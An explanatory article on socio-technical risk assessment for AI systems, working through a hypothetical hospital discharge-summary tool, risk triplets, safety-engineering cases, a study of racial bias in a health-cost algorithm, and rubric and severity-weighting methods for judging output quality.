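# Socio-technical risk assessment for AI systems: finding where outputs lead to harm in use

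## What the assessment looks for, and why output quality alone does not answer it

Socio-technical risk assessment means finding where an AI system's outputs will harm people in the setting where an organisation uses it. Assessors examine the socio-technical system, which is the model together with the people, rules, organisations and other software that act on its outputs. They try to predict harms before release and keep looking for them afterwards. They also test the outputs, but this isn't enough, because many wrong outputs do no harm and some correct ones do.

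In a hypothetical hospital, an AI tool each month drafts 10,000 discharge summaries, the letters a hospital uses to hand a patient's care back to the family doctor. A hospital doctor checks and signs each draft, and the family doctor and the patient act on it.

In one draft, the tool misspells "physiotherapy". The doctor misses it, the family doctor reads past it, and no harm results. In another, the tool leaves out that the hospital stopped the patient's blood thinner. The doctor signs the draft in a hurry, the family doctor renews the old prescription, and the patient bleeds. A third draft has no errors, but the patient does not understand that "withhold anticoagulation pending renal review" means stopping the tablets until someone has checked the kidneys, and keeps taking them. A reviewer comparing the drafts with the hospital record would mark down the misspelling and pass the instruction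 that the patient could not understand.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that linked better discharge letters to fewer complications after discharge, and poor or late ones to medication errors and preventable readmissions. According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026), more than fifteen years of research has found that the reports doctors write without AI are also often incomplete or late.

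### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | The stopped blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the AI system produces: a prediction, score, text, alert or action | The draft summary |
| Outcome | What then happens to users and other people because of the output and what someone did with it | The patient takes the tablets again and bleeds |
| Failure mode | A specific way in which a component, a step or a use of the system goes wrong | The tool omits a change of medicine |
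| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions in its surroundings are unfavourable | The family doctor holds a signed summary with the wrong medicines |
| Harm | An adverse effect on people, organisations or the environment | The bleeding and the return to hospital |
| Risk | A harmful scenario together with its likelihood and its severity | The whole course of events, how often it happens and how bad it is |

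Some failure modes don't involve the model, such as a doctor signing a discharge summary without reading the medicine list. Counting failures also doesn't measure harm. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025) found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 AI-written German summaries, a third of which gave the wrong age for the patient. A wrong age might have no effect or might lead someone to choose the wrong dose, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

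The term "hazard" needs the most care, because a hazard can occur without anyone being hurt. The family doctor might remember why the hospital stopped the tablets, or the patient might have thrown them away. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that is driving too fast and failing to recognise pedestrians. That is a hazard, but a crash also requires a pedestrian in the robot's way. Safety engineers work on hazards because they can design them out, whereas they have little control over who steps into the road.

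### Risk as a set of triplets

The traditional engineering definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the full set of triplets,

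R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where N is the number of scenarios on the list. Read aloud, one triplet for the hospital tool might go: "The draft omits a stopped blood thinner, the doctor signs it, the family doctor renews the prescription and the patient bleeds; this happens in 2 of every 10,000 summaries; it costs the patient a week in hospital." The figures are invented. Note that the likelihood covers everything from the omission to the bleed. The omission alone will be more common, since doctors and pharmacists catch some of them and some patients come to no harm.

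Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to shorten the definition to "probability times consequence", as people often do, because multiplying makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a death counts as 1,000 units of damage and an unnecessary phone call as 1. A death in one summary out of 10,000 and a phone call in one out of ten both come to 0.1 units per summary, but no hospital would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the whole distribution. They would sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which shows how likely damage is to reach any given size. Kästner notes that risk managers still commonly multiply when they need a ranking.

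A harder problem is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics of an American study of nuclear reactor safety said they distrusted it because of the scenarios its analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. One piece of evidence is that nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would be on the list. This approach is reasonable for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it, but an AI tool in its first month provides very little such evidence, and assigning a probability to "other" doesn't identify the scenarios in it.

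They also distinguish frequency, which someone can count over repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. A hospital with 10,000 summaries a month can count how often the tool omits a medicine, but it has to rely on judgement for a scenario it has never seen.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, restate the triplets for AI systems in safety-critical work and object that neither the equation nor the standards built around it contain a term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose a multiplier between 0 and 2 that lowers or raises the risk accordingly. The gap is real, but a multiplier may be the wrong way to fill it. A scenario that includes the hurried doctor and the family doctor already contains the social part and shows where to intervene, whereas a multiplier of 1.3 would show only that the risk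 is higher.

### Where the idea came from

The study of people and machines as one system began in coal mining. Around 1949, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were studying Britain's newly nationalised pits, where productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in Yorkshire and reported that the men on one seam worked in small groups, swapped roles and shifts, and largely supervised themselves. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there. The conventional parts of the same pit, where mechanisation had come with coercive supervision and each man was confined to one task, had the industry's usual problems.

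Trist concluded that results depended on the fit between equipment and work organisation, and that engineers had a choice about how work was organised. In a later study of Durham pits, Trist, Higgin and colleagues date the socio-technical approach to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper. The Yorkshire seam is suggestive evidence at best. Better roof control had made a different mining method possible there, so the organisation was not the only thing that had changed, and Trist was describing his own project thirty years later.

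Safety researchers took up the same unit of analysis for accidents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew it as a stack of levels running from government and regulators through company management down to staff and the hazardous work itself, and treated safety as a problem of control across all of them. One of his cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the details. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who normally stayed to check had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light, and the open car deck let the water run to one side. The accident killed 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed to Zeebrugge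 with the same hazard, its doors open, and arrived without incident.

Rasmussen argued that designers, schedulers and crew had each made decisions that looked sensible from their own position, and that none of them could see how the decisions combined. He also thought that such organisations drift towards accidents under pressure to cut costs. A hospital could drift in the same way if managers gave doctors less time for checking because the tool had worked well for a few months.

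### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software safety for about four decades, argues that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

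Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as specified, and shut down the engines, causing the lander to crash. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

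The summary that the patient could not understand has the same structure. The tool was meant to summarise the record accurately and the doctor to check for errors, and the summary had none. One could argue that the requirement was wrong, and that the summary would count as an ordinary failure if the specification had said the patient must be able to follow it. Leveson would largely agree, since her column in *Communications of the ACM* traces virtually all software-related accidents to unsafe requirements. But studying the tool does not reveal the missing requirement, so someone has to check whether the patient understands the summary at home.

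A safe system can also contain unreliable parts. If the tool sometimes produced no draft, it would be unreliable but fairly harmless, as long as a doctor then wrote the summary. Kästner advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and building protection around it. For the hospital, that might mean a separate check that compares the draft's medicine list with the pharmacy record and blocks the signature when they differ. A more accurate model still helps by making dangerous drafts rarer, but it doesn't prevent harm from the ones that remain.

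*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) brought this argument to machine learning, where computer scientists routinely describe a model by its inputs and outputs alone. The paper uses the example of scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing. A developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment stays below some percentage. But the model only produces the score, and a judge then decides on release, bail or detention. Judges follow the scores only some of the time, and may depart from them more often for some defendants than for others. A guarantee that doesn't account for what judges do may therefore not hold in court.

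### Benchmarks, quality ratings and security tests

Most measurement still covers only the model or its output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures, from 257 papers, of whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% of the measures examined the model, 43% the output, and a quarter how users interact with the output; some examined more than one of these. The paper found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Its collection closed in February 2024 and covers only published computing research, so it leaves out measurement that companies do privately.

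Even a careful rating of outputs leaves most of a triplet blank. Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians at a Dutch university hospital rate 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and in the total score the concision offset the omissions. Yet a shorter summary doesn't help a patient whose medication change was left out. The difference did appear in the ratings of trust, where both reviewers of a summary trusted it for 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. The researchers had switched off editing to judge the raw text, whereas in routine use doctors must review and edit it. That was a sound way to study the output, but it leaves open how many omissions doctors would miss and what would happen to those patients.

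A benchmark, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, is even further removed from the setting where the model is used. Its score stays the same wherever the model is installed, even though the risk changes. Leveson's column describes software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

Security testing, unlike risk assessment, starts with an attacker. Kästner describes how a few stickers in the right places can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. Fog, rain on the lens or a tilted sign can also mislead the model without an attacker, and most of a risk assessment deals with ordinary disturbances like these. In a hospital, they would include incomplete notes and tired doctors. Security testing and risk assessment overlap when an attack would produce a hazard the assessment already lists, such as a falsified medicine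 list.

### Who carries it out, and what they can see

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. The people who could assess an AI system know very different things, so they may judge its risk differently.

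The developer can inspect and change the model and its instructions, but rarely sees the system in use on a ward at the end of a shift. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can watch its own staff and read the complaints it receives, but often has little access to the product's internals. In the Dutch study, the supplier of the hospital's record system chose the model and kept the exact wording of its instructions secret, and the researchers could not substitute another model. An outside assessor is more independent but usually has less access, depending on what the developer and deployer agree to share.

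NIST's *Measure*, part of a US government playbook for managing AI risk, recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers, and consulting users and affected communities. (NIST is revising the underlying framework.) *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for involving so many people. A data scientist and a caseworker in the same employment service will understand the same system differently, because each sees different parts of it. In the blood-thinner triplet, the developer can estimate how often the tool drops a medicine and the hospital can estimate how often its doctors notice, but the family doctor and the patient are the ones who find out what happened next.

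### The order of the steps

Assessors first describe the system in use and its goals, and decide what counts as a good output. They then list the possible harms and the people who could suffer them, drawing partly on records of past incidents. They have two main methods for tracing how those harms could come about. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part or step can fail and follow the effects forward. With system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe decisions and missing feedback, even where no part has failed. Leveson rejects FMEA for safety analysis, while Kästner recommends it for working out what a wrong prediction could lead to. Assessors can use FMEA for that purpose and STPA for the rest. Next they rate severity and likelihood, then test the predictions at three levels, from the model alone up to live operation. Finally, they meet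 the formal and legal requirements and judge whether the assessment itself is reliable. The order is looser in practice, because a test with real users will often reveal a scenario that nobody had listed, and the assessors then have to go back and trace it.

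## Describe the system in use and connect model measures to goals and user outcomes

Assessors begin by describing how people use the system in practice. A supplier's manual for the discharge tool might state that a doctor reviews every draft, but not how long the doctor spends on it, whether the doctor has met the patient, or who receives the letter. Without those facts, assessors can't tell which errors would reach a patient, or whether a better model score would help anyone.

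### Four questions about the system in use

One way to organise the description is CIDA (context, input, decision and action), which comes from BABL AI, a consultancy that assesses and audits AI systems. In *Ensuring LLM Safety*, an article on the firm's website, Werner (2025) gives the four questions to answer: what real-world setting the system operates in, what data or prompts go into it, how the model turns them into decisions, and what consequences follow. In *Algorithmic Risk & Impact Assessments*, BABL AI's course for practitioners, students write up the answers as a "CIDA narrative" before they turn to stakeholders and measures.

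In 2021, BABL AI's founder, Shea Brown, argued for this kind of description in a framework for ethical audits of algorithms, proposed with Davidovic and Hasan. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they wanted auditors to record how people use an algorithm's output in making decisions, and whether a human takes part in the resulting action. Hasan, Brown and colleagues make a similar argument in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, drawing on four years of consulting, though they don't use the name CIDA. CIDA is a sensible checklist, but outsiders can't check how many harms the approach found or missed, because confidentiality agreements prevent the assessments from being published.

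People who use CIDA also differ on what "decision" covers. Werner uses it to mean how the model processes its input. Ayşegül Güzel's guide for civil-society organisations, published by Hive Mind, applies the framework to a chatbot that screens people seeking legal aid, and puts questions about human review under the same heading. Recording both is safest for the discharge tool, because it selects what to leave out of a draft before the doctor decides whether to sign it.

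| Question | The discharge tool in use (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Context | The hospital bought the tool to get letters out sooner. Doctors sign drafts at the end of a shift, spend about four minutes on each, and have not always treated the patient. |
| Input | The tool reads the doctors' notes, the test results and a medicine list that the record system copies from the pharmacy every night. |
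| Decision | The tool selects what goes into the draft and how to word it. The doctor then edits the draft, signs it or throws it away. |
| Action | The hospital sends the letter to the patient and the family doctor. At some practices a clerk updates the repeat prescriptions from it before the family doctor has read it. |

The nightly copy and the clerk matter more than most of what the assessors could learn by testing the model. Because the medicine list is copied nightly, it can be almost a day old, so if a doctor stops a blood thinner on the morning of discharge, even a model that makes no errors may still list it. The hospital was counting on the family doctor as a second check, but where a clerk updates the prescriptions, the patient may collect the tablets before the family doctor sees the letter.

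Assessors find where outputs lead to harm by following an output from the system to the person it affects and asking everyone along the way what they do with it. Hasan and colleagues recommend tracing a product from vendor to client to end user. They also interview the people who act on its output, partly to learn how those people might misread it and what training they have had. The answers help assessors choose which technical tests to run, since nobody can test for everything. For example, software that ranks job applicants may often reject good candidates, which is unfair to them and defeats the employer's purpose. It may also often recommend poor candidates, which matters most for jobs such as medicine or engineering. Assessors therefore need to know which job the employer is filling before they can decide which error rate to prioritize.

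People tend to describe the review they are supposed to do, so assessors should check these accounts against records. Spain's VioGén system uses answers to 35 questions to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Güzel reports that Eticas, a civil-society organisation, audited the system from outside and found that police accepted the algorithm's rating 95% of the time. The officers may still have been thinking about each case, since they would also agree that often if the ratings were nearly always right. But an assessor who wrote only that "an officer reviews the rating" would have counted on a safeguard that rarely changed the rating.

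Inputs can also mislead when assessors don't know the setting. Jordan's Takaful programme uses 57 indicators to rank families by poverty and decide who receives cash. Human Rights Watch found that it counted owning a car against families who needed one to fetch water. The record of the car was accurate, but owning it didn't show that a family was better off, as the programme's designers had assumed.

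### From the organisation's goals down to the model's

The description should also cover what each party wants from the system. Kästner's chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* sorts these goals into levels, using the example of an invented company that sells marketing services to law firms. The company plans a chatbot for lawyers' websites that will answer simple legal questions and pass on the contact details of visitors who may need a lawyer.

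Organisational goals are at the top, and here the goal is profit. Profit is slow to appear, so companies watch leading indicators, which are earlier measures they expect to move with profit, such as the number of lawyers who license the chatbot. Product goals describe what the chatbot should achieve, such as connecting lawyers with potential clients. User goals differ, as the lawyers want clients and the visitors want legal advice. Model goals are almost always some form of accuracy, in this case how often the model correctly interprets a question and gives a sensible answer.

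A better model doesn't always lead to the outcomes a company wants. Kästner gives the example of a made-up company that licenses a chatbot to lawyers for their websites. The company wants good conversations to lead more visitors to leave their details, which should bring the lawyers more clients and the company more licence renewals. But a model that is better at answering legal questions can also answer ones that visitors would otherwise have taken to a lawyer. The visitors are pleased, but the lawyers get fewer clients and may stop paying for the chatbot. Kästner concludes that a basic model may be good enough, and that the company might even want the chatbot to refer visitors with hard questions to the lawyer instead of trying to answer. Kästner also cites a hotel booking service where, in many experiments, better models didn't lead to more bookings.

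The company's solution suits the company but may not be safe for visitors. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may miss a court deadline if they get no answer about it, and neither the accuracy score nor the number of licences would show that. Assessors therefore need to include the goals of people who bring in no money and people who never use the product. In Kästner's example, the second group includes defendants who face arguments prepared with a chatbot's help.

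For the hospital, the organisational goal might be safe care within its budget, with the share of patients who return within 30 days as a leading indicator. The product goal is a correct and readable letter on the day of discharge. The hospital doctor wants to finish the paperwork, the family doctor wants to know what has changed, and the patient wants to know which tablets to take. The model goal is a draft that agrees with the record. The link between such a draft and safe care depends on a series of assumptions.

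| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A draft that agrees with the record gives the correct medicines | Assumption. It fails whenever the copied medicine list is out of date. |
| A faster draft leaves the doctor more time for checking | Assumption. The hospital may use the time for other work. |
| More time for checking means fewer errors in the signed letter | Assumption. It depends on what doctors look at. |
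| A correct letter leads to the right prescription | Assumption. It depends on who at the practice reads the letter, and when. |
| The patient understands the letter and follows it | Assumption. Nobody has asked the patients. |
| Better letters mean fewer patients return to hospital | Some evidence. Earlier research links poor or late letters to preventable readmissions, but not for this tool. |
| Fewer returns mean safe care within the budget | Assumption. Some patients may come to harm without returning. |

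The link between faster drafts and more checking looks especially weak. If the tool saves ten minutes per letter (an invented figure), managers may well use the time to discharge more patients. Doctors who have just read fifty good drafts may also read the next one less closely. A more accurate model would then put fewer errors into the drafts, but doctors would miss a larger share of them.

To find out, the hospital needs a measure that someone else could reproduce. Kästner suggests imagining a dispute in front of a judge, with an independent party recalculating the figure. The hospital would therefore need to write down the measure, the data to collect and the calculation. For checking time, the measure could be the median time between opening a draft and signing it. The record system would log both moments, and the hospital would calculate the median for each ward every month, leaving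 out drafts that stayed open for more than half an hour. The median would measure how long drafts stayed on the screen, but not whether anyone read them.

No hospital can measure every link at once. Kästner, drawing on Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, considers a measurement economical only if the better decisions it allows are worth its cost. The hospital might therefore start with checking time, which is easy to log. If checking time fell, there would be an obvious response, such as limiting how many drafts one doctor signs per shift. The readmission rate is closer to what the hospital cares about, but it changes slowly and for many reasons, so a change in it would be weak evidence about the tool.

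### From an attribute of the system to a harm

Rismani and colleagues set out a second chain, based on safety engineering, that traces how the system could cause harm, whereas the chain of goals traces how it is supposed to help. An attribute is an observable property of the system or one of its parts. A measure quantifies the attribute, and a criterion is the threshold that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones. An unacceptable value can signal a hazard, which can lead to harm. They define harm by what people experience once the system is in use.

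For software that helps a bank decide on loans, the attribute is how it distributes approvals, the measure compares approval rates between groups, and the criterion might be that the rates are equal. If they aren't, the hazard is that one group is systematically approved less often, and the harm occurs when the bank turns down people who should have had a loan.

One attribute of the discharge tool is how completely it reports changes to a patient's medicines. The hospital could measure this as the share of drafts that include every change in the pharmacy record, with an illustrative criterion of 99.5%. The quality-assurance team, which decides what standard outputs must meet, would set the real criterion. If the share fell below the criterion, family doctors might be receiving signed letters with the wrong medicines (the hazard), which could cause a patient to bleed (the harm). With 10,000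 drafts a month, the tool could meet the criterion and still leave something out of 50 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those omissions the doctors catch, which needs a separate measure.

Of the 791 measures in Rismani and colleagues' review, only 213 (27%) have a stated criterion, and few of the papers behind those discuss where the threshold should lie. Most of the stated criteria concern fairness and require equal results for different groups. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as selecting a disadvantaged group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most advantaged one. Criteria for explanations can be even vaguer, such as requiring a good explanation to be "stable" but leaving practitioners to decide how stable.

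Researchers sometimes have good reason not to give a criterion. The tolerable rate of omissions depends on the ward and the patients, which someone publishing a general measure of completeness can't know. The deployer therefore has to set the threshold, and the review suggests that deployers will find little help in the literature.

Few measures also cover what happens when people act on an output. The review includes 198 measures of allocative harm, in which people lose money, services or opportunities. Of these, 84% assess the model and 70% the output, but only 7% assess the user's interaction with it. Apart from a few papers on energy use and emissions, the review found hardly any measures that took time into account, and none of the papers discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring. This gap matters for a hospital whose doctors may check outputs less carefully after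 six months of good results.

Many measures that readers might take as evidence of harm indicate only a hazard. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of sentences that a language model completes with offensive content. A high score suggests that people who read the sentences could be harmed, but it doesn't show whether anyone was. Rismani and colleagues recommend distinguishing measures of hazards from measures of harm. For their own classification, two researchers agreed on the first 100 measures and the lead author then classified most of the rest. This took judgement, so another team might classify some measures differently.

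### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, who get dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software covered about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records.

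The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers used data from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

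The algorithm accurately predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, which was what its manufacturer had built it to do. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the automatic threshold, compared with about 12% of the whole sample, so a crude check of who was on the list might have suggested that the algorithm favoured them.

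But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores, they also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, Black patients' share of those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

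The bias arose because cost is a poor measure of need when some people get less care than others. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that more of them accepted preventive care when the doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, a model that correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients would rank them below equally sick White patients.

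The researchers then trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. For the patients each model placed in its top 3%, the table shows their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and how many of them were Black.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
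| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonable choices by the usual standards of prediction, but the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help was nearly twice as high under one model as under another.

The doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The hospital could truthfully have said that doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but that description would have left out how little those decisions reduced the bias.

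The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs. In the chain of goals, the model goal was to predict spending and the product goal was to find people who needed help. Connecting the two required an untested assumption that spending reflected need equally well for everyone. A CIDA description would have put "predicts next year's costs" close to "offers extra care to the sick", which might have prompted someone to question that assumption. But people across the industry knew both facts and carried on, and only a comparison with patients' health records showed that the assumption was false.

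Obermeyer and colleagues show that sicker people lost places in a programme widely considered effective, but not how much worse their health became as a result. They didn't follow the patients who missed out, and they worked from health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from such programmes.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national data of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but had it predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the researchers were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop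 a better predictor for a future version. The 84% reduction comes from predictions on existing data, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients got a place.

The hospital with the discharge tool could make a similar mistake if it judged the drafts by how little doctors change them, which is easy to measure because its record system logs every edit. A doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because there was no time to read it. The tool could therefore score best on the wards with the fewest staff, where doctors check the drafts least.

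## Decide what good output means: the work of quality-assurance teams

The number of edits doctors make depends as much on their workload as on the quality of the drafts, so the hospital needs a separate standard for what makes a draft good. Setting one is difficult because there is no single right way to write a discharge summary. Two doctors can write good summaries of the same hospital stay that differ in length and detail. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied teams at Microsoft that were building language models into products. One participant said that the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times.

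Someone has to decide what good output means, and that decision determines which harms anyone will notice. Suppose the hospital's quality-assurance (QA) team decides that a letter is good if it agrees with the hospital record. The letter the patient couldn't understand will then pass, and the monthly quality report will look fine however many patients misread such letters. If the team adds that patients must be able to tell which tablets to take, the same letter fails, even though the tool hasn't changed.

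### Construct, measurement and criterion

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models for *Results-Actionability Gap*. They distinguish three decisions that teams often treat as one: choosing the construct (the quality they care about), the measurement and the criterion. For the hospital, the construct might be that patients can act on the letter. To measure it, a nurse could phone 50 patients the day after discharge, ask which tablets they are taking, and compare their answers with the pharmacy record. The criterion might be that 48 of the 50 answer correctly (an invented figure).

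A team can get any one of these wrong and the others right. A readability formula would be cheaper than phone calls, but most formulas measure only word and sentence length. "Hold the tablets until review" would score as very easy to read, even though some patients would take "hold" to mean "keep".

One interviewee worked for a company that measured groundedness, meaning whether a chatbot's answers stick to the documents it was given. Colleagues had chosen this construct because they objected to it least. When the interviewee asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would get the product pulled. The company had no criterion for acting on the score, so no result could have changed what it did.

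### From real letters to a rubric

The QA team starts with real outputs. It should take a random sample to estimate how common each error is, and separately pick out difficult cases, such as patients on fifteen medicines or drafts made from patchy weekend notes. It shouldn't use the second group to estimate error rates, because it chose those letters for their difficulty.

Domain experts then read the letters and write down what is wrong in their own words. For discharge summaries, the experts are a ward doctor, a pharmacist and a family doctor, and some patients should read them too. Some evidence supports reading outputs before writing any rules. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The two who graded outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one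 of them came across rules that weren't in the instructions to the model. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Eight of the nine also liked the criteria the tool suggested, so a model's suggestions may help once the experts have made their own notes.

Next, the team groups the notes. "Says continue aspirin, we stopped it" and "no mention of the new inhaler" both go under "medicine change missing or wrong". For each group, the team writes a definition, an example that fits and a similar one that doesn't. These make up the rubric, the written criteria that reviewers apply. The team also keeps a small set of letters with agreed verdicts, often called a golden set, to test new reviewers and new versions of the tool.

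Some requirements shouldn't be open to trade-offs. In an example from Microsoft's *Evaluating output quality*, a guide for designers, an assistant that prepares people for meetings can earn up to two points for listing the main risks, but "no invented facts" is a condition it must pass. Microsoft's *Define good output quality* recommends checking that an output is faithful to its source before asking whether it is useful. If the notes say that a team discussed a delay and decided nothing, a summary that presents the delay as decided has failed, however clear and actionable it is. In the hospital, the equivalent failure would be a draft that says "statin stopped" when the notes say "consider stopping statin".

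### Severity weights, as translators use them

The team also has to decide how much worse one error is than another. Translators have worked on this for years, because two good translations of a page will differ and the client still needs to know whether to accept one. One widely used scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), began in 2014 in an EU-funded project. A reviewer marks each error in a sample of text and records its type, such as omission or mistranslation, and its severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the current default penalties as 0, 1, 5 and 25 points.

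| Severity | Points | Meaning in MQM | In a discharge summary (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | The reviewer would have put the follow-up date first |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | "Physiotherapy" has a spelling mistake |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on use or understanding, for example through a change of meaning | The letter asks for a blood test but doesn't say when |
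| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | The letter omits that the hospital stopped the blood thinner |

A text's penalty is the sum of these points for all its errors, each multiplied by a weight for the type of error, which is 1 unless the team changes it. For example, a summary with six minor errors would score 6 × 1 = 6 penalty points, while one with a single critical error would score 1 × 25 = 25. A plain error count would rank the first summary as worse, and a hospital that relied on it would have its supplier work on minor errors such as spelling instead of the critical one.

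To compare texts of different lengths, MQM usually converts the total to points per 1,000 words. In Lommel and colleagues' example, a text passes with up to 10 points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones. But averaging can hide the serious errors that the weights are meant to emphasize. Suppose the hospital scores ten summaries of 400 words each, and the only error is that one summary doesn't mention that the blood thinner was stopped. That error adds 25 points over 4,000 words, or 6.25 per 1,000, so the batch passes. Many schemes therefore fail a text automatically for one critical error, and the hospital should do the same.

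The penalty values are a choice. Lommel and colleagues ask that penalties rise exponentially with severity, to reflect the growing risk, but they don't derive 5 or 25 from data on the consequences of errors. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500 in its *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. A text with two major errors is worse than one with seven minor errors under the MQM defaults (10 points against 7), but better under the Parliament's ratio (6 against 7). A team can check how much this matters by scoring the same letters with both sets of weights. If the ranking changes, it depends more on the weights than on the evidence.

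Severity also depends on what the text is for. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, says that there is no universal metric and that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another. A wrong age, for example, matters far more for a child whose dose depends on it than for an adult with a broken wrist. Thresholds vary for the same reason. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept 5 points per 1,000 words in a legal translation and 28 in technical help that users write for each other. (These severities describe errors in a text. Rating how severe a harm is, as part of a risk, is a separate step.)

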